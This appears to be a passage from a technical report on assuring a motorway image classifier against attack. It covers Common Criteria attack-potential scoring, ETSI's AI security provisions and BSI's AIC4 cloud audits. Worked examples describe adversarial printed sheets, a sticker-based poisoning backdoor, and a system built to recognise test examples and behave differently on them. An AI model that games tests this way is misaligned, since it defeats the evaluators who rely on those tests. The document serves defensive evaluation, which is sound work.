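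ETSI describes coverage measures for deciding when a team has tested enough, such as the share of a network's units that the tests activate. High coverage does not establish robustness, and ETSI cites a paper by Dong and colleagues titled *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. ETSI also warns testers to make sure that the system has not been built to recognise the test examples and behave differently on them. This is a particular risk with a shared database of adversarial examples, which ETSI considers justified because attacks often transfer between models.

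The ETSI report covers only testing of the learned component. Integration testing is needed to check whether the lane closes when the classifier is wrong.

### Resistance to an attacker of stated strength

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer states the product's security claims in a document called the Security Target, and an independent laboratory checks them. The developer also chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The laboratory looks for weaknesses, tries to exploit them and scores the attacks that succeed.

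The scoring method is in the evaluation methodology, ISO/IEC 18045. ISO (2026) published its fourth edition in May 2026. The points below come from Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), which has the same technical content as the corresponding ISO/IEC text, according to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024). An evaluation under the fourth edition should use the points in that edition instead.

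| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to a fortnight; 4 for up to a month, 7 for two, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five and 17 for six; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none (the attack is impossible in practice) |
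| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The sum of the five factors is the attack potential, and it falls into one of five bands:

| Points | Attack potential needed | Highest level the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

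AVA_VAN.3 requires a product to resist attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential, AVA_VAN.4 those with Moderate potential, and AVA_VAN.5 those with High potential. The lowest-scoring successful attack determines which level the product can meet. If the laboratory finds three working attacks, with scores of 22, 17 and 11, the product can meet AVA_VAN.2 at best. A laboratory that misses a lower-scoring attack will therefore overrate the product. Common Criteria also warns that several weaknesses may be easier to exploit together than their separate scores suggest, and that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology.

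The developer must supply more evidence at higher levels. At AVA_VAN.1, the laboratory works from the Security Target, the user guidance, the product and public information. It also receives design documents at AVA_VAN.2, part of the implementation at AVA_VAN.3 and all of it at AVA_VAN.4.

The search for known attacks also widens at higher levels. At the two lowest levels, the methodology does not expect evaluators to know specific conference papers or university theses, which is where researchers publish most attacks on learned models. A laboratory could therefore follow the method at AVA_VAN.2 without reading about the attacks most likely to work.

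### Rating the printed sheet twice

Suppose an expert designs the printed sheet that makes the classifier label a stopped lorry "clear". The work takes a month and relies on technical documents that the supplier shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, which makes them restricted knowledge. The expert also needs an ordinary computer, a large printer and less than a day on the motorway.

The expert then publishes the design software. A second attacker, who is familiar with such systems but could not have invented the attack, has the same documents and finishes in a day.

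| Factor | Expert | Points | Proficient user with the published tool | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One month | 4 | One day | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 3 | Restricted | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| Total | Moderate | 14 | Basic | 7 |

The score halves and the attack falls two bands, although the classifier is the same. The first rating was compatible with AVA_VAN.3, but the second is too low for any level. If the published tool made the restricted documents unnecessary, the score would fall to 4. The first rating was also close to a boundary. If the expert had needed only two weeks, its score would have been 12, in the Enhanced-Basic band.

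ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a specification on applying AVA_VAN, warns developers about this effect. As people refine and distribute attacks, a system that once resisted High attack potential may come to resist only Basic. A claim of this kind therefore needs a date:

| Label | Element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G9 | Goal | On 1 December 2026, no attack scoring below 14 points makes the classifier label a stopped vehicle "clear" |
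| C6 | Context | Scores follow the table in CEM:2022 |
| A6 | Assumption | The laboratory found the cheapest working attack |
| Sn5 | Solution | Evaluation report with each attack, its score and its result |

The published tool would be a defeater for any later version of G9. A6 is the weak point from the start because it depends on the laboratory's skill and on which papers its staff have read.

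### Tables for particular products

Evaluators of some products already use adapted scales. The EU's certification scheme, EUCC, has supporting documents for smartcards and for hardware protected by tamper-resistant boxes, such as lorry tachographs. The EU's certification group endorsed the current versions in March 2025, but the Commission had not yet adopted them when the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published them.

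ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) divides each attack into two phases. Identification covers developing the attack and showing that it works, and exploitation covers repeating it on another device with the first attacker's instructions. Evaluators score both phases and add the results. A phase that takes between a week and a month scores 3 points in identification and 6 in exploitation, so an attack that stays slow to repeat scores higher. If identification reveals a master key shared by every card, exploitation scores no points. A finished design for the printed sheet is similar to such a key, because the next driver only has to print it.

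Under the smartcard document, certification bodies set a date after which evaluators stop awarding points for developing a published attack. ENISA assumes that the first attacker shares everything, but acknowledges that rival criminal organisations might not.

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) goes further in replacing general terms with specific ones. It grades 53 tools, from soldering irons (standard) to three-dimensional X-ray scanners (bespoke), and sets its own score bands. To claim resistance to a High attacker, a security box must withstand every attack scoring below 35 points, compared with 25 on the general scale. Scores from different tables are therefore not comparable, so G9 would mean little without C6.

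### Where the scale fits machine learning badly

Attacks that transfer between models complicate the score for knowledge. Suppose only a few of the supplier's staff can see the classifier's weights, which makes them critical information. An attack that needs the weights (11), an expert (6), a week's work (1) and easy access (1) scores 19, in the Moderate band. If the expert instead trains a substitute model on public images, the attack might need a month (4) but no inside information (0), which lowers the total to 11. The evaluator should use the lower-scoring combination, but a laboratory that tests only with the real weights will miss it. Assuming full knowledge was cautious in the operator's attacker model, but here it makes the classifier look stronger, because an attack that requires more knowledge scores more points.

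The number of queries an attack needs is a poor guide to its rating, because queries are a form of access and the general table measures access in days and in numbers of product samples. An attack that needs 1,000 queries could take minutes if the supplier runs a public demonstration of the classifier, and would score 0 for both time and access. On the motorway, an attacker who stopped ten times a day would need 100 days, which scores 13 for time and 10 for access, a total of 23 before counting any expertise. Control-room staff would probably notice long before then, in which case the window of opportunity is "none" and the attack is not counted.

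Many attacks on classifiers succeed only some of the time. The basic model in Common Criteria leaves out chance, although evaluators may cite chance to justify a different rating. Its worked example for guessing attacks converts probability into time. The system in the example accepts pass numbers of at least four digits, and in the worst case 5,026 are possible. An attacker who can try 60 an hour needs 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours.

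The operator could treat the printed sheet the same way. Suppose the second attacker's sheet works on one stop in twenty and the attacker stops once a day. Success takes 20 days on average, which raises the score for time from 0 to 4 and for access from 1 to 4. The total rises from 7 to 14, which returns the attack to the Moderate band. This rating is hard to accept as a measure of safety, because the first stop still has a 5% chance of leaving a stationary lorry in an open lane, and about five of a hundred drivers trying once each would succeed. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but a sheet that fails in dull light may fail every day for a week. Someone guessing pass numbers, by contrast, is certain to find the right one eventually.

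Poisoning attacks are hard to rate because it is unclear how much of the elapsed time to count. Suppose an attacker spends an afternoon uploading photographs with yellow stickers, then waits eight months for the supplier to download them, train the classifier and put it into service. The attacker is proficient, uses public information and needs no special access or equipment. If only the afternoon counts, the attack scores 3 and is rated Basic. If the wait counts too, time alone scores 19, and the total of 22 is rated High.

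The general methodology defines elapsed time as the total time an attacker takes to find the weakness, develop the attack and sustain the effort of mounting it. This does not clearly settle whether waiting counts. For security boxes, ENISA counts labour time unless the attack method imposes a minimum wait, and divides unattended time by three. Applying that division here would reduce eight months to less than three, giving a total of 13 and a rating of Enhanced-Basic. Counting only the afternoon seems right for the motorway, because waiting requires almost nothing from the attacker.

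### Proposals to adapt the scale

ISO/IEC 25959, a standard now in preparation, would define an attack-potential table for image recognition based on deep learning, including video surveillance. The British Standards Institution's *ISO/IEC NP 25959* proposes the new table because the general one contains nothing specific to deep learning and its four attacker levels do not match the three assurance levels in the EU Cybersecurity Act (basic, substantial and high).

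The proposal would express the five factors in terms that researchers already use: black-box or white-box knowledge, computing time on graphics processors, the minimum number of queries, and how hard the change is to see. A laboratory could then use the scale to choose which attacks to test. Without it, the laboratory would have to work through a large literature. About 2,750 research papers from 2022 to 2024 have "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software weakness.

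The selection would depend on the risk to users:

| Risk | Example | Attacks to concentrate on |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personal image recognition with no security role | Black-box attacks that need little knowledge of deep learning |
| Significant | Automated shop checkout | Physical attacks that researchers have demonstrated in the real world |
| High | Object detection for autonomous driving | White-box attacks on the same or similar defences, adapted to real cameras and lighting |

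The motorway classifier belongs in the last row. Filtering by effort would help with the problem of a laboratory that reads too little, but the effort reported in a paper can become outdated. An attack that took an expert a month may take a day once somebody releases a tool for it. The visibility of the change also needs care, since a motorist who wants to fool a camera may not mind if other drivers see a strange poster.

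ETSI's specification on AVA_VAN addresses the mismatch in levels by assigning 0–9 points to the Cybersecurity Act's basic level, 10–13 to substantial and 14 or more to high. Under this mapping, publishing the tool would move the motorway attack from high to basic.

The project is at an early stage. The Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI 25959* (2025), records that it was registered on 18 September 2025, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026) describes it as a working draft in March 2026. Eight national standards bodies supported it, according to the programme entry for a conference talk on 1 October, ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026). The same working group is preparing ISO/IEC 26160, which ISO describes as AI-specific notes on the Common Criteria's assurance requirements and evaluators' tasks. It is also studying whether the idea of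 a fixed product under evaluation suits AI and cloud services.

Outside the standards bodies, Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026) uses almost the same five factors to rate the technical ease of attacks: time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access.

Neither the proposal for ISO/IEC 25959 nor the working group's March statement reports a trial evaluation. They therefore give the operator no evidence on whether two laboratories would give the printed sheet the same score, or whether systems with higher ratings suffer fewer successful attacks. Agreement between laboratories could be tested fairly cheaply by giving several of them the same classifier and comparing their scores for each factor.

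### AI agents and the effort of an attack

AI agents could lower attack-potential ratings in the same way as a published tool. The 2026 verification competition provides some indirect evidence, because the developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, relied on an AI coding tool. Verifiers often include attack code, so building one takes some of the same skills as building an attack. But nobody measured how long the same people would have taken without the tool, or had them attack a deployed system, so the result cannot be converted into attack-potential points.

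If an agent let a proficient user do the expert's month of work in a day, the first rating would fall from 14 to 7, even if no one published a tool for this particular attack. If the user were a layman with the same documents, the rating would be 4. The agent itself would add nothing to the rating, because readily available software counts as standard equipment.

The distinction between expert and proficient attackers may be the first to become unclear. ENISA's smartcard document defines experts as able to create new attacks and adapt complex ones, while proficient attackers can only adjust settings as a manual describes. Researchers broke many published classifier defences by adapting attacks to each one. An AI agent that can do this would give proficient users the skill that the three extra points for an expert are supposed to represent.

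The operator can measure the effect on its own system. At each review of G9, the laboratory could ask a proficient tester with a current agent to repeat the attack, record the hours and documents used, and score the attack again.

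## Process requirements: ETSI's work on securing AI

ETSI's requirements for securing AI cover where a classifier's training images came from, who could have altered the classifier before delivery, and how quickly the operator could replace it. They do this mostly by specifying what companies must do and document. Attack tests and ratings provide little information on these matters because they measure how the finished classifier behaves under attack.

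ETSI's requirements mainly produce evidence for process claims, which state that somebody did something, such as testing a release. The operator's argument also needs outcome claims, which state that the system has a property, such as recognising a lorry with a printed sheet on it.

### From a problem statement to a European Standard

ETSI's first reports on securing AI contain no requirements. In December 2020 it published a problem statement on threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of machine learning at each stage of its life cycle. The current edition is *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025). In March 2021 ETSI published a survey of defences. The survey also covers the limitations of those defences in certain use cases, according to *Certification and evaluation*, a list of standards compiled by KIOS, a research centre at the University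 of Cyprus.

The requirements came from the British government, which consulted on a draft code between May and August 2024. It published the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) the following January. Four fifths of respondents endorsed the government's plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures measure support for the principles, not whether they stop attacks. After the consultation, the government added a principle on transferring and disposing of data and models.

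Respondents had also asked for help implementing the code, so the government commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) announced that the government would submit the code and the guide to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI published the code as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and the guide as a technical report, TR 104 128, in May. The specification then went through ETSI's approval procedure for European Standards and became EN 304 223 in December.

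ETSI (2025) counted 13 principles and 72 "trackable principles" in the specification. The European Standard also has 72 numbered provisions, of which 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only recommendations. The provisions that matter most for evasion and poisoning have the same wording as in the voluntary British code, apart from spelling, and the European Standard adds no measure of robustness.

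ETSI's committee has since turned to narrower subjects. ETSI (2026) announced a report applying the principles to generative AI, and its *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) may suit claims about the cloud platform the motorway supplier uses for training.

### Four provisions and their records

In ETSI's terms, the motorway supplier is a developer and the motorway operator is a system operator. Four provisions bear most directly on the argument about attacks:

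| Provision | Outcome it names | Record that would show compliance | Claim the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 ("shall") | The system withstands attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Threat model, list of defences, test case for each defence | The supplier considered these attacks and built these defences |
| 5.2.5-1 ("shall") | None | Security assessment report | The supplier tested the release |
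| 5.2.4-2 ("shall") | None | Account of how the supplier obtained public training data, its origin and its use | The supplier knows where its public images came from |
| 5.1.3-4 ("should") | None, and it accepts that a higher level of risk will remain | Monitoring records and dated reviews | The supplier and operator kept the risk under review |

Provision 5.1.2-2 is the only one of the 72 that names resistance to adversarial attack as a property of the system. It requires developers and system operators to ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No useful image classifier could comply with a literal reading, because an attacker with a large enough perturbation budget always succeeds. A literal reading also conflicts with 5.1.3-4, under which more risk remains in AI systems whatever controls a company applies. On the weakest reading, a supplier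 complies by showing that it designed some defence. ETSI gives no attacker model, perturbation budget or success rate that would define a requirement between these two readings, and a separate provision lets system operators choose controls in line with their own risk tolerance.

ETSI's definitions add to the uncertainty about whether 5.1.2-2 covers poisoning as well as evasion. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which describes evasion. But it also defines data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, although poisoning corrupts training data. The operator should probably assume that 5.1.2-2 covers both.

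ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) suggests how to meet each provision. For 5.1.2-2, the developer models the threats during design, selects standard controls against them, documents each control and links it to test cases that verify that it works. The motorway supplier might list the printed sheet as a threat, choose adversarial training as the control, and test the classifier on photographs of 500 stopped lorries with a sheet attached. Suppose the classifier misses 40 of them. The supplier has followed every step of the guide and its file is complete, but only the test result is evidence of the classifier's resistance, and neither the provision nor the guide settles whether a classifier with a miss rate of 8% "withstands" the attack.

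Provision 5.2.5-1 has a similar gap. Developers must test every system as part of a security assessment process before releasing it, but the provision does not require the system to pass. It also does not list any attacks. The guide advises basing the tests on the threat model and, for a fraud detector, including evasion. For techniques, it refers readers to ETSI's report on security testing.

This makes the threat model very important, since a threat missing from it will probably be missing from the tests too. ETSI recommends that threat models address AI-specific attacks "such as" data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. The last two are privacy attacks, and evasion is not on the list. A supplier that treated these examples as the whole list could produce a threat model and a matching test report without ever testing an evasion attack, such as a printed sheet held in front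 of a camera.

Several provisions that would make the evidence more convincing are only recommendations. They include using independent security testers, sharing test findings with the operator, and repeating the security tests after a major update. An operator who wants these should put them in the contract, because a supplier can conform to the standard without them.

### How much a record proves

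Good security records are still some evidence of robustness, because careful suppliers probably build better classifiers. Suppose that 90% of suppliers with robust classifiers keep complete records, and that 60% of suppliers with fragile classifiers do. If half of all classifiers are robust, finding complete records raises the probability that a classifier is robust from 50% to 60%, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. Finding incomplete records lowers it to 20%, since 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

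These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry is probably real. Most competent companies can produce a threat model and a test report, so having them is only weak evidence that a classifier is good. Failing to produce them is a serious warning, which a reviewer can treat as a defeater. The evidence from having them would become weaker still if customers began to demand conformity, because suppliers of fragile classifiers would then keep the same records as everyone else.

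Some records describe a control whose effect the operator can calculate. A developer that lets outside customers query its model through an interface must apply controls against attacks through that interface, and ETSI gives rate limits as an example. If an attack needs 1,000 queries and the developer allows each account 100 a day, the attack takes ten days with one account and one day with ten. The configuration file shows that the limit exists, but how much protection the limit gives depends on how hard it is to open another account.

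Records also affect how far a reviewer can trust a test result. Suppose the supplier reports that the printed sheet failed. A log of every test run would show whether the supplier tried one sheet or a hundred, and whether it left out an earlier run in which the attack worked. In the guide's example of what to share, the developer of a fraud detector tells operators that the detector rejects fewer evasion attacks when a transaction involves a vendor the customer already uses. Similarly, the motorway operator might be told that the sheet works much better on white lorries, which would be more informative than an average over all lorries.

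### Poisoning, supply chains and recovery

The case for process evidence is much stronger for poisoning than for evasion. Testers can test for evasion by attacking the finished classifier with printed sheets, but neither ordinary tests nor local proofs would reveal the sticker backdoor. Records of the training data at least cover what the attacker had to tamper with.

ETSI acknowledges in Provision 5.2.4-2 that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", and gives this as the reason for documenting public data. ETSI also recommends recording the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of each download. Developers can then check whether a reported poisoning attack reached their own data.

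Suppose the supplier trained version 3.0 of the classifier on public images downloaded up to 1 March, and version 3.1 on a million images downloaded up to 1 June. In September, a researcher reports that someone had been uploading photographs of cars with yellow stickers to a photo-sharing site since 10 April. The supplier searches its log and finds 640 images downloaded from that site after that date, all of which were used to train version 3.1. The operator goes back to version 3.0 the same day, while the supplier removes the images and retrains.

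Without the download times, the supplier could not tell whether version 3.0 was safe, because the contents of a web address can change, as the ATLAS exercise on expired domains showed. An address and a time still do not identify the image itself, so the supplier could also store a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the hashes of known poisoned files. ETSI's provisions on public training data do not mention this.

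The records would enter the operator's argument like this:

| Label | Element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G10 | Goal | The supplier can trace every public image used to train version 3.1 to an address and a download time |
| A7 | Assumption | The log is complete and nobody has altered it |
| Sn6 | Solution | Download log for version 3.1 |
| G11 | Undeveloped goal | Version 3.1 contains no backdoor that makes it label a stopped vehicle "clear" |

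Sn6 supports G10 directly, and a reviewer can check it by choosing images at random and looking them up. Sn6 gives G11 almost no support because, in the example, the supplier's log for version 3.1 was just as complete in August, when the backdoor was in service, as in September. The 640 images make up only 0.064% of the public data, which is within the 0.1% that assumption A3 allows the attacker. A3 may therefore have been true throughout, although 640 is only the number reported.

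ETSI's supply-chain provisions partly support assumption A4, that nobody tampers with the model or the software used to build it. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes for any model components they give to others. The operator can check the files on its roadside equipment against these hashes to confirm that it is running what the supplier released. This check provides strong evidence about tampering after release. But if somebody at the cloud company altered the model during training, the supplier would hash the altered model and every check would still succeed.

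Companies also have to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. This would help if the supplier built it on someone else's pre-trained network, though it would probably miss a backdoor. Where an outside company is responsible for some of the risk, system operators should obtain assurance that the company can manage that risk. For small organisations, the guide suggests asking providers, including cloud hosts, for a simple self-assessment checklist, which would record the provider's own judgement of its security.

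Process evidence is strongest for recovery. ETSI requires developers and system operators to create, test and maintain a recovery plan, and recommends that system operators be able to restore a "known good state". An operator could test this by holding a drill, timing how long its staff take to reinstall version 3.0, and repeating it at night with a smaller team. If they finish within 30 minutes every time, the operator has measured an outcome that no attack on the classifier could show, although it concerns the organisation and not the model.

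Deciding which state is good is harder. If the attacker had started uploading in January, version 3.0 would also have the backdoor, and even a recovery drill that went perfectly would restore a compromised classifier. The recovery plan therefore depends on using the download log to identify the last version trained before the poisoned images arrived. If every stored version is suspect, the operator needs a fallback that doesn't use the classifier, such as staff watching the cameras.

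### Assessing conformity

The guide does not give assessors a method for deciding whether the motorway classifier conforms to 5.1.2-2. ETSI puts verification of conformity outside the guide's scope, although readers can use its examples when they write a test plan. The method should come from TS 104 216, which the European Standard cites as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against its provisions. That specification was still in development in January 2026, according to the public-sector news service WiredGov. No announcement of its publication appears to have followed, so for now assessors have to devise their own checks.

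Two competent assessors could easily disagree about the motorway classifier. One might read the threat model, confirm that each defence has a test case, and accept the classifier. Another might hire testers to design an attack against the supplier's particular defence, see it succeed on one lorry in five, and reject the classifier. Both could justify their decision using the wording of 5.1.2-2. TS 104 216 would help the operator's argument most if it required assessors to examine the result of an attack under a stated attacker model as well as the paperwork. If assessors can rely on documents alone, a certificate of conformity will only add to the evidence about process.

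ISO/IEC is preparing a document on much the same subject, ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft in 2025. It is meant to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate security threats to AI systems throughout their life cycle. Because it offers guidance instead of requirements, a supplier could use it to choose defences but could not present conformity with it as evidence. The operator should check its status in ISO's catalogue before citing it.

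### Keeping evidence current

All of these records go out of date when the supplier retrains the classifier, the operator replaces a camera or somebody publishes a better attack. The guide takes "regularly" to mean anything from continuous checks for high-risk systems to annual checks for lower-risk ones. ETSI's committee on testing methods has gone further in TS 104 008, a technical specification for replacing occasional audits with automated, continuous ones. ETSI (2026) argues that a one-off audit is no longer enough for systems that change through updates, retraining and new data.

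ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) divides the assessment into stages. The organisation first chooses the requirements it wants to conform to. It identifies the relevant qualities and risks, derives measurable requirements and metrics from them, and sets up the measurements. It then gathers evidence continuously during development and operation, and updates the system's conformity status as results come in. The organisation can assess itself, use a third party or seek certification.

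In the motorway example, the requirement might be provision 5.1.2-2 and the risk might be the printed sheet. The metric could be the share of stopped lorries that the classifier recognises in a fixed set of 500 pictures that include such sheets. Whenever the supplier changed the model, software would repeat this test and mark the system as non-conforming if the share fell below a limit. The software could also flag every proof and test report that refers to version 3.1 as soon as version 3.2 goes into service.

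The method turns a vague provision into a number that somebody still has to choose. ETSI's two worked examples are a support assistant that might leak personal data and a demand forecaster whose input data may drift. Neither concerns evasion or poisoning. Drift monitoring is poor at detecting attacks on single pictures. If the cameras record 100,000 pictures a day, replacing one can change the day's average brightness by at most a hundred-thousandth of the full scale, far less than a passing cloud would.

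Automated tests also check only the attacks they contain. If a researcher publishes a new way to design printed sheets, the classifier could keep passing the old collection every night even though any driver with a printer could defeat it. The operator therefore needs a person to review new attacks at set intervals and add the relevant ones to the collection. MITRE's monthly ATLAS releases would be a convenient prompt for these reviews, and the date of the last addition should appear beside the conformity status.

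## Independent audit: the German BSI's AI cloud criteria

The motorway supplier trains its classifier on another company's cloud platform, which neither the supplier nor the operator can easily inspect. An independent auditor's report would be stronger evidence than the self-assessment checklist that ETSI's guide suggests. The German BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) provides criteria for such audits. The catalogue covers cloud services that use standard machine-learning methods and improve by training on data.

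### AIC4 and C5

BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4) is intended for cloud providers, their auditors and their customers, and its use is voluntary. It suggests considering an audit if machine learning could affect the service's security, or if customers need to know how the provider uses machine learning. BSI wrote the criteria mainly for methods such as random forests and deep neural networks, and gives image classification as a typical application.

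AIC4 may not apply to the supplier's cloud company. It becomes relevant if the company runs a managed training service, but a general cloud audit would be more suitable if the company only rents out computers. *Explainable AI*, a guide from Cognigy, a chatbot company that has been through an AIC4 audit, explains that an audit can cover one trained model or a whole workbench on which customers build their own models.

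AIC4 extends C5, the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue, which BSI first published in 2016. C5 covers matters common to all cloud services, and AIC4 adds only what is specific to AI. For example, C5 criterion OIS-06 requires systematic risk management, and AIC4 criterion SR-02 requires the provider to include AI-specific attacks in that process. KPMG, which sells these audits, says a provider needs a valid C5 attestation first. BSI also calls C5 a prerequisite, but accepts that a provider could in principle combine AIC4 with a comparable catalogue instead.

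Customers usually need both reports. Ordinary IT security methods cannot fully protect a model against evasion and poisoning, according to *Security of AI-Systems*, a Fraunhofer AISEC study for BSI. But an intruder with a stolen administrator password could replace the motorway classifier without using either attack.

AIC4 has seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. The areas that matter most for the motorway argument are data management and security and robustness. Data quality helps less than its name suggests, because a poisoned photograph can be sharp, well lit and correctly filed.

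### Type 1 and Type 2 attestations

The auditor works under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial accounts, and issues a signed opinion called an attestation. A Type 1 attestation covers whether the provider has designed suitable controls and put them in place. A Type 2 attestation also covers whether the controls worked over a period. Cognigy describes the AIC4 audit as having two similar phases, a few months apart.

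Published C5 attestations differ in type and in the period they cover. The audit behind centron's *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026) reviewed the company's description of its control system. SEEBURGER's *Attestation by an independent auditor* (2025) is a Type 2 attestation and covers 11 June to 10 December 2025. HKKG's *Audit opinion* (2025), on the cloud company CloudFerro, covers a full year.

Suppose the motorway supplier's cloud company requires two people to approve any access by its staff to a customer's training data. For a Type 1 report, the auditor would read this rule and check that the software enforces it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would also select past access requests and look for both approvals.

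If the auditor checks 25 randomly chosen requests and finds both approvals every time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 12% of requests lacked an approval. If 5% had lacked one, the auditor would still have had a 28% chance of finding nothing wrong, since 0.95²⁵ is about 0.28. An attacker needs only one request with a missing approval, and two dishonest employees could approve each other's requests without breaking the approval rule.

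The auditor reports failed controls as exceptions. According to Cognigy, providers usually go through a readiness assessment with the auditing partner to find problems before the audit. This may well improve the controls, but it also gives the operator a reason to ask how independent the auditor was, since BSI warns that a report's value depends on the auditor's qualifications and independence.

### Criteria for security and robustness

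The table below follows BSI's guidance on AIC4, except for attack testing, where it follows Cognigy's summary. The examples of what an auditor might inspect are illustrative.

| Subject | What the provider documents | What an auditor might inspect | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (SR-02) | The AI-specific attacks it has considered | The analysis, its date and the decisions that followed | Analysis of the threats, with no maximum risk |
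| Attack testing | Its tests for malicious attacks | Test plans and logs | Regular tests, with no pass mark |
| Countermeasures | The safeguards it chose | Settings and change records | Appropriate safeguards, with no minimum effect |
| Protection of training data (DM-02) | Who may read or change the data | Permissions and a sample of access requests | Appropriate access management, with no limit on poisoned data |
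| Account of robustness | The form and extent of the robustness, and its limitations | Whether the test records agree with the account | A transparent account, with no minimum level |

The risk assessment under SR-02 depends on how the provider sees its own service. A company that sells a training platform has no cameras, so it might analyse stolen credentials and data extraction but never consider a printed sheet on a lorry. That analysis would be sensible for the company but would give the motorway operator no evidence about evasion.

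An auditor would accept twelve monthly log entries as evidence that the provider runs attack tests regularly, even if every test used only the Fast Gradient Sign Method.

"Effectiveness" in a Type 2 report, which is also easy to misread, means that a control operated as the provider described. Suppose the control is adversarial training before every release, and the records confirm it for all 12 releases in the period. The auditor can call the control effective even if a printed sheet fools all 12 models, unless the provider's description includes a target for the test result.

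DM-02 covers access to data the provider holds. It would help protect the operator's own footage while the supplier stores it in the cloud, which supports the part of assumption A3 that the attacker controls none of that footage. It does little about the yellow-sticker photographs, because the supplier downloaded them itself and uploaded them with valid credentials. Since DM-02 is about data, the operator should check that the audited access controls also cover the trained weights.

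The account of robustness could be the most useful part of the report. BSI's guidance requires it to give the form, extent and limits of the robustness. A provider could do this by writing that its classifier kept the correct label on 71% of test pictures under Projected Gradient Descent at ε = 2/255, and that it had not tested printed patterns. The auditor should object if a provider writes only that its models resist common attacks.

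*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri et al., 2026) sets a stricter standard. It defines a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions and according to stated acceptance criteria. The 71% account lacks only the acceptance criterion, so an auditor can check whether the figure is accurate but cannot decide whether it is high enough.

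An auditor also needs access to check the figure. Owotogbe and colleagues describe "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and internal test results, in addition to black-box and white-box access. An auditor with only documents could confirm that the 71% appears in the provider's log, but would need white-box access to rerun the attack.

BSI's 2021 summary of AIC4 describes a baseline level of security that independent auditors can reliably assess, but its guidance says that the extent to which robustness can be audited is "an open question at present". Both can be true if auditors can reliably assess the controls but not the robustness that the controls are supposed to produce.

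### The attestation in the motorway argument

The operator can use an attestation to replace part of assumption A4, that nobody tampers with the model, with a goal about the cloud company. Suppose the supplier trained version 3.1 on the company's managed service in June 2026:

| Label | Element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G12 | Goal | The cloud company's controls on access to the supplier's data and models worked while the supplier trained version 3.1 |
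| C7 | Context | The managed training service, as the audit reports describe it |
| A8 | Assumption | The auditor's samples represent how the controls worked throughout the period |
| A9 | Assumption | The supplier managed its own passwords, permissions and storage settings correctly |
| Sn7 | Solution | C5 and AIC4 Type 2 reports for 1 January to 30 June 2026, with no exceptions for these controls |

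C7 matters because large cloud companies sell many services and an audit may cover only some of them. The dates also matter because Sn7 no longer covers the training if the supplier trains version 3.2 in October. The operator then has to wait for the next report or rely on the company's word that nothing has changed.

A9 is necessary because an audit of the provider does not cover what customers do. Cognigy acknowledges this for its own platform, where customers design the dialogues and so influence how the AI behaves. In the motorway case, the supplier chooses the training images, the network and the attack tests. If one of its engineers leaves the storage folder open to the public, a stranger could replace the images even if every control at the cloud company works perfectly.

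An exception in the report would be a defeater for G12. If 2 of the 25 access requests lacked a second approval, the operator could ask whether either involved the supplier's data. If neither did, that would resolve those two requests, but perhaps 8% of the requests the auditor did not sample had the same fault.

Even without exceptions, G12 gives almost no support to G5, on recognising vehicles when an attacker is present, or to G11, on the absence of backdoors. BSI states that a report does not by itself show that a service is robust enough for a given application. Customers have to judge that themselves and bear the remaining risk. BSI recommends that they request both reports regularly, for instance once a year, and analyse them in depth, because BSI neither selects the auditors nor reviews their reports.

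### Uptake and misreadings

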